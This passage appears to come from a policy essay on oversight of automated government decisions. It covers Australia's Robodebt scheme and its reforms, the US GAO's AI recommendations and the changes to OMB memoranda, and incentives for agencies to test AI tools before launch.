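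The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, examined Robodebt in the same year. Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at Social Services, had received strong advice against the proposal in January 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) describes how she left the 2014 legal advice out of one reply to the Ombudsman and made misleading statements in another. The Commission found that Wilson and Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services officers in 2015. It cleared four other people and had too little admissible evidence to refer either Wilson or Withnell for prosecution.

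The Royal Commission blamed a drive for savings, poor relations between the two departments, and pressure to "just get it done", which left concerns "either unexpressed or unheard". The scheme probably also became harder to stop as it grew. In January 2015, officials would only have had to drop a draft proposal, but by 2017 they would have had to admit that the government had been demanding money unlawfully.

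### Credit, blame and short tenures

A minister is more likely to publicize a new system than the fact that caseworkers caught 70 planted errors. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found a similar bias among American voters, who rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. There appears to be no equivalent study of officials who check AI systems, so applying the result to them is an inference. Robodebt fits the pattern, since the branch that devised it was under pressure to do more compliance work.

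A delay also attracts blame more easily than a hidden mistake. If the benefits office postpones a launch by a month to test claims from weekly-paid workers, everyone can see that the date has slipped and who asked for the delay. If it launches on time, the harm falls on scattered families who may each think they filled in the form wrongly. The Mandarin reported that Jason Ryman at Human Services shared a colleague's reservations about the Robodebt proposal but felt he had no time to stop. Once a government has counted savings in its budget, a delay also leaves a gap that somebody has to explain. Human Services had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, so the promised savings never arrived.

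Leaders may leave before the results of their decisions are clear. Scott Morrison became Australia's social services minister in December 2014, signed the briefing on the Robodebt proposal in February 2015 and moved to the Treasury that September. Heavy public criticism came later, by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In the United States, GAO found in 2004 that chief information officers at major agencies typically stayed about two years, while many of them thought they needed three to five to be effective. That finding is old and doesn't cover Chief AI Officers, but a leader who expects to stay two years has little personal reason to pay for a test set that will be most useful in the fourth year.

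### Familiar suppliers and slow purchases

It is hard to tell whether an agency stays with a supplier out of habit or for good reasons. A known supplier already has security approval and understands the old database, and nobody has to defend choosing it. In *Winning by Default* (2022), Kang and Miller studied American federal technology contracts, which often attract only one bid. They found that agencies gained less from finding extra bidders than one might expect, partly because officials could negotiate a good price with a single seller. Corruption and administrative costs seemed to matter little. A single bid is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, although a low price does not show how easily the agency could switch suppliers.

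Slow purchasing probably gives companies that already sell to an agency another advantage. If a contract takes two years to award, as Veterans Affairs leaders said it can, and the supplier replaces its model every six months, the model the office tested at the start will be four versions out of date when the contract begins. An official who wants a current model will be tempted to order through an existing contract, as FEMA did with its planning tool. The benefits office could reduce the problem by specifying the results it requires on its test claims instead of a particular model, and repeating the test just before it signs.

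### When paperwork replaces checking

Paperwork that should record a check can instead protect officials who never made one. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that in September 2017, lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify Robodebt's use of averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful. The Royal Commission concluded that the department had obtained "cover". Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme but never took delivery of PwC's critical report.

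American agencies have also counted paperwork as progress, though with far less serious consequences. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about AI inventories, plans and staffing. The Transportation Department later sent GAO an inventory that followed the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy.

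By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of GAO's 35 recommendations, and in April 2026 GAO still listed the other 31 as open. Issuing a document was enough to close each of the four, and none required proof that an AI system made fewer mistakes. Two were closed by an OPM memorandum, the third by the Department of Transportation's plans, and the fourth by a presidential order that set a schedule for OMB.

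The count of 31 recommendations may make agencies look worse than they are, because GAO's comments on them all date from 2024. Fifteen concern inventories, and most of the agencies involved have since published newer ones. But at least eight agencies told GAO they would finish some of the work by dates between September 2024 and January 2025, and more than a year later all of those recommendations were still open.

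### Ninety-four requirements

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, federal laws, executive orders and guidance contained 94 AI requirements that applied across government or had government-wide implications. It also found ten executive branch groups with a role in overseeing or advising on AI. FedScoop's *AI requirements are racking up across government, GAO says* called the requirements an "onslaught".

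No single agency has to meet all 94 duties. Many apply to only one office each. For example, GSA must run an AI centre of excellence, and the National Science Foundation must review a scholarship programme. GAO's summary of the duties for agencies in general has nine entries, including an annual inventory, a Chief AI Officer, an AI strategy and a policy on using AI. That is manageable for a large department, but a small agency may find it harder because one person might have to read every document to find out which parts apply.

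The rules also changed during GAO's count, which began in November 2024. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order, which contained more than 100 requirements, and in April OMB replaced both of its 2024 memoranda. GAO had closed its recommendation on OMB's schedule because of Biden's order, six months before Trump rescinded it, and the recommendation still counts as implemented.

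### What survived the new memoranda

OMB replaced its 2024 memorandum on using AI after about a year and its memorandum on buying AI after about six months. The replacements kept most of the structure.

| Subject | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with the heaviest duties | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | High-impact AI |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024, with extensions possible | 3 April 2026 |
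| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Letting people choose a human instead | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Not required |
| Chief AI Officers, inventories, impact assessments and waivers | Required or allowed | Kept |
| Contract terms to limit lock-in | Included | Kept |

The cleaner lost more from this change than the agency's managers did, because two of the deleted duties would have helped her learn about the score or avoid it, while most of the remaining ones concern how an agency organises itself. The inventory may have been kept partly because Congress put it into a 2022 law and Trump had signed an order requiring one in 2020. An agency can reasonably expect a duty with that kind of backing to last beyond the next election.

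The change also weakened the incentive to act early. An agency that ignored the first deadline gained 16 months, while one that met it had to sort its systems into a new category. Officials who saw this may well delay acting on the next set of rules. No survey appears to have tested whether they do.

### The case for fewer rules

Some officials and suppliers think the rules are the main obstacle. Greg Barbaccia's complaint about unnecessary bureaucracy and Palantir's call for GSA to withdraw its contract clause reflect this view. The strongest argument for it is that delay also harms people. In the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, children had fewer injury-related hospital admissions when social workers could consult a risk score. If that result held in another county, spending an extra year approving the same tool would have led to more of these admissions there.

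Robodebt partly supports the critics. Australia already had an ombudsman, a tribunal, an information commissioner and an office coordinating government legal work, and the Royal Commission found that none of them had hindered the scheme. A fifth body with the same weaknesses might only have added correspondence without stopping it. But officials treated the law on fortnightly income as an obstacle to a proposal that should have been stopped. That law was clear and sensible, and following it would have prevented most of the harm.

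The American figures do not suggest that rules have blocked adoption. While the stricter Biden rules were coming into force, reported AI uses at 11 agencies that GAO examined rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Adoption might have been faster without those rules, and some of the growth may reflect better reporting. The totals also don't show whether rules delayed the most valuable tools, which often affect benefits or health and so face the most checks.

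The benefits office can compare the harm from delaying a new assistant with the harm from launching it without review. Suppose the assistant would shorten the wait for a decision by two weeks for 2,000 new claimants a month. A three-month review would leave 6,000 claimants waiting two weeks longer. If the assistant wrongly rejects an extra 1 per cent of claims, launching it without review would harm 20 claimants a month. The office could undo most of that harm if it found the fault within six weeks. If the fault lasted four years, as Robodebt's did, it would affect 960 claimants. A quick launch is therefore easier to defend in an office that audits its decisions and can reverse them, which many offices in a hurry can't do.

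### What Australia has repaired

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Less than a year after its formal response, the government said it had fully implemented 28 of them, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. The latest official table appears to be the department's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024).

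Most of the changes to the budget process are complete. A proposal to Cabinet must now state whether it needs new legislation, and whether the government's solicitor has agreed with any legal advice on the question. A law in force since February 2025 strengthened the Ombudsman's powers to investigate departments, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the budget and Ombudsman reforms should be enough to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct.

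The recommendations on automation itself have moved more slowly. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted both and consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). A government spokesperson quoted in Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) said in September 2026 that consultations were continuing. Chaney, an independent MP, had introduced a bill that month to set safeguards, and it was still before parliament in late November.

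Some guidance has since changed. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a computer system needs express authority in law before it can make an administrative decision under legislation. But parliament can still authorise an unsafe system. In June, Santow and Sacher criticised a bill for allowing automated decisions in the national disability scheme with few safeguards.

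The government is also restarting an older system. In October, officials confirmed that they would resume some of the most severe automated welfare penalties, which they had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the responsible department promised IT changes, better guidance and training. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions. The long suspension shows that officials can now stop a faulty system, but people facing penalties still need evidence that the restarted system works.

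### What makes agencies act

Deadlines work best when missing one has consequences. OMB's April 2026 deadline led Veterans Affairs to complete its records and withdraw four systems from use, but Homeland Security published its update three months late with no visible penalty. The dates that agencies gave GAO had even less force, because the agencies had set those dates themselves and GAO cannot enforce them.

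Auditors can find problems that deadlines alone do not uncover, provided officials answer them honestly. SBA's inspector general found that the fraud pilot was missing from the agency's inventory, and SBA accepted the resulting recommendations. The Australian Ombudsman investigated the right subject in 2017 but relied on officials who misled the office. Giving auditors stronger powers to obtain documents should help more than making another recommendation.

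Courts have forced the clearest changes, but each ruling covers only one system. The Australian government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, days before the Federal Court made orders against it in Deanna Amato's case. The scheme ended in 2020. In the Netherlands, a court ruling ended SyRI. But the Australian ruling came five years after Mason's email. The government had avoided an earlier ruling when Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, because officials recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court no dispute to decide.

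Budget conditions apply before an agency has spent the money and needs to defend the result. From the late 1990s, the US Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from spending its computer modernisation money until it had submitted plans that met set conditions and GAO had reviewed them. The IRS wrote the plans because it had no other way to get the money. The condition improved the plans, but the modernisation ran years late, and the IRS still relies on a taxpayer database from the 1960s.

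Australia's new Cabinet rules are also a condition on funding, and they apply at the stage where Robodebt was approved. They would have forced officials either to disclose the legal problem or to make a specific false statement that the government solicitor could contradict. No public example of the rules stopping a proposal appears to exist, and Cabinet confidentiality would make one hard to find. In a statement published by Medianet (2025), a welfare council urged the government to relax that confidentiality, arguing that greater openness might have ended Robodebt much sooner.

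A finance department could go further and release the benefits office's second-year funding only after an outside auditor had planted errors and measured how many the caseworkers caught. The office would then lose money by skipping the check, and its manager would have a good reason to delay a launch. The pass mark would have to allow for hard cases, or the office might ask for easier errors. The office should also keep its funding for caseworkers after a failed test, because a cut would leave staff who already miss mistakes with even less time for each claim.
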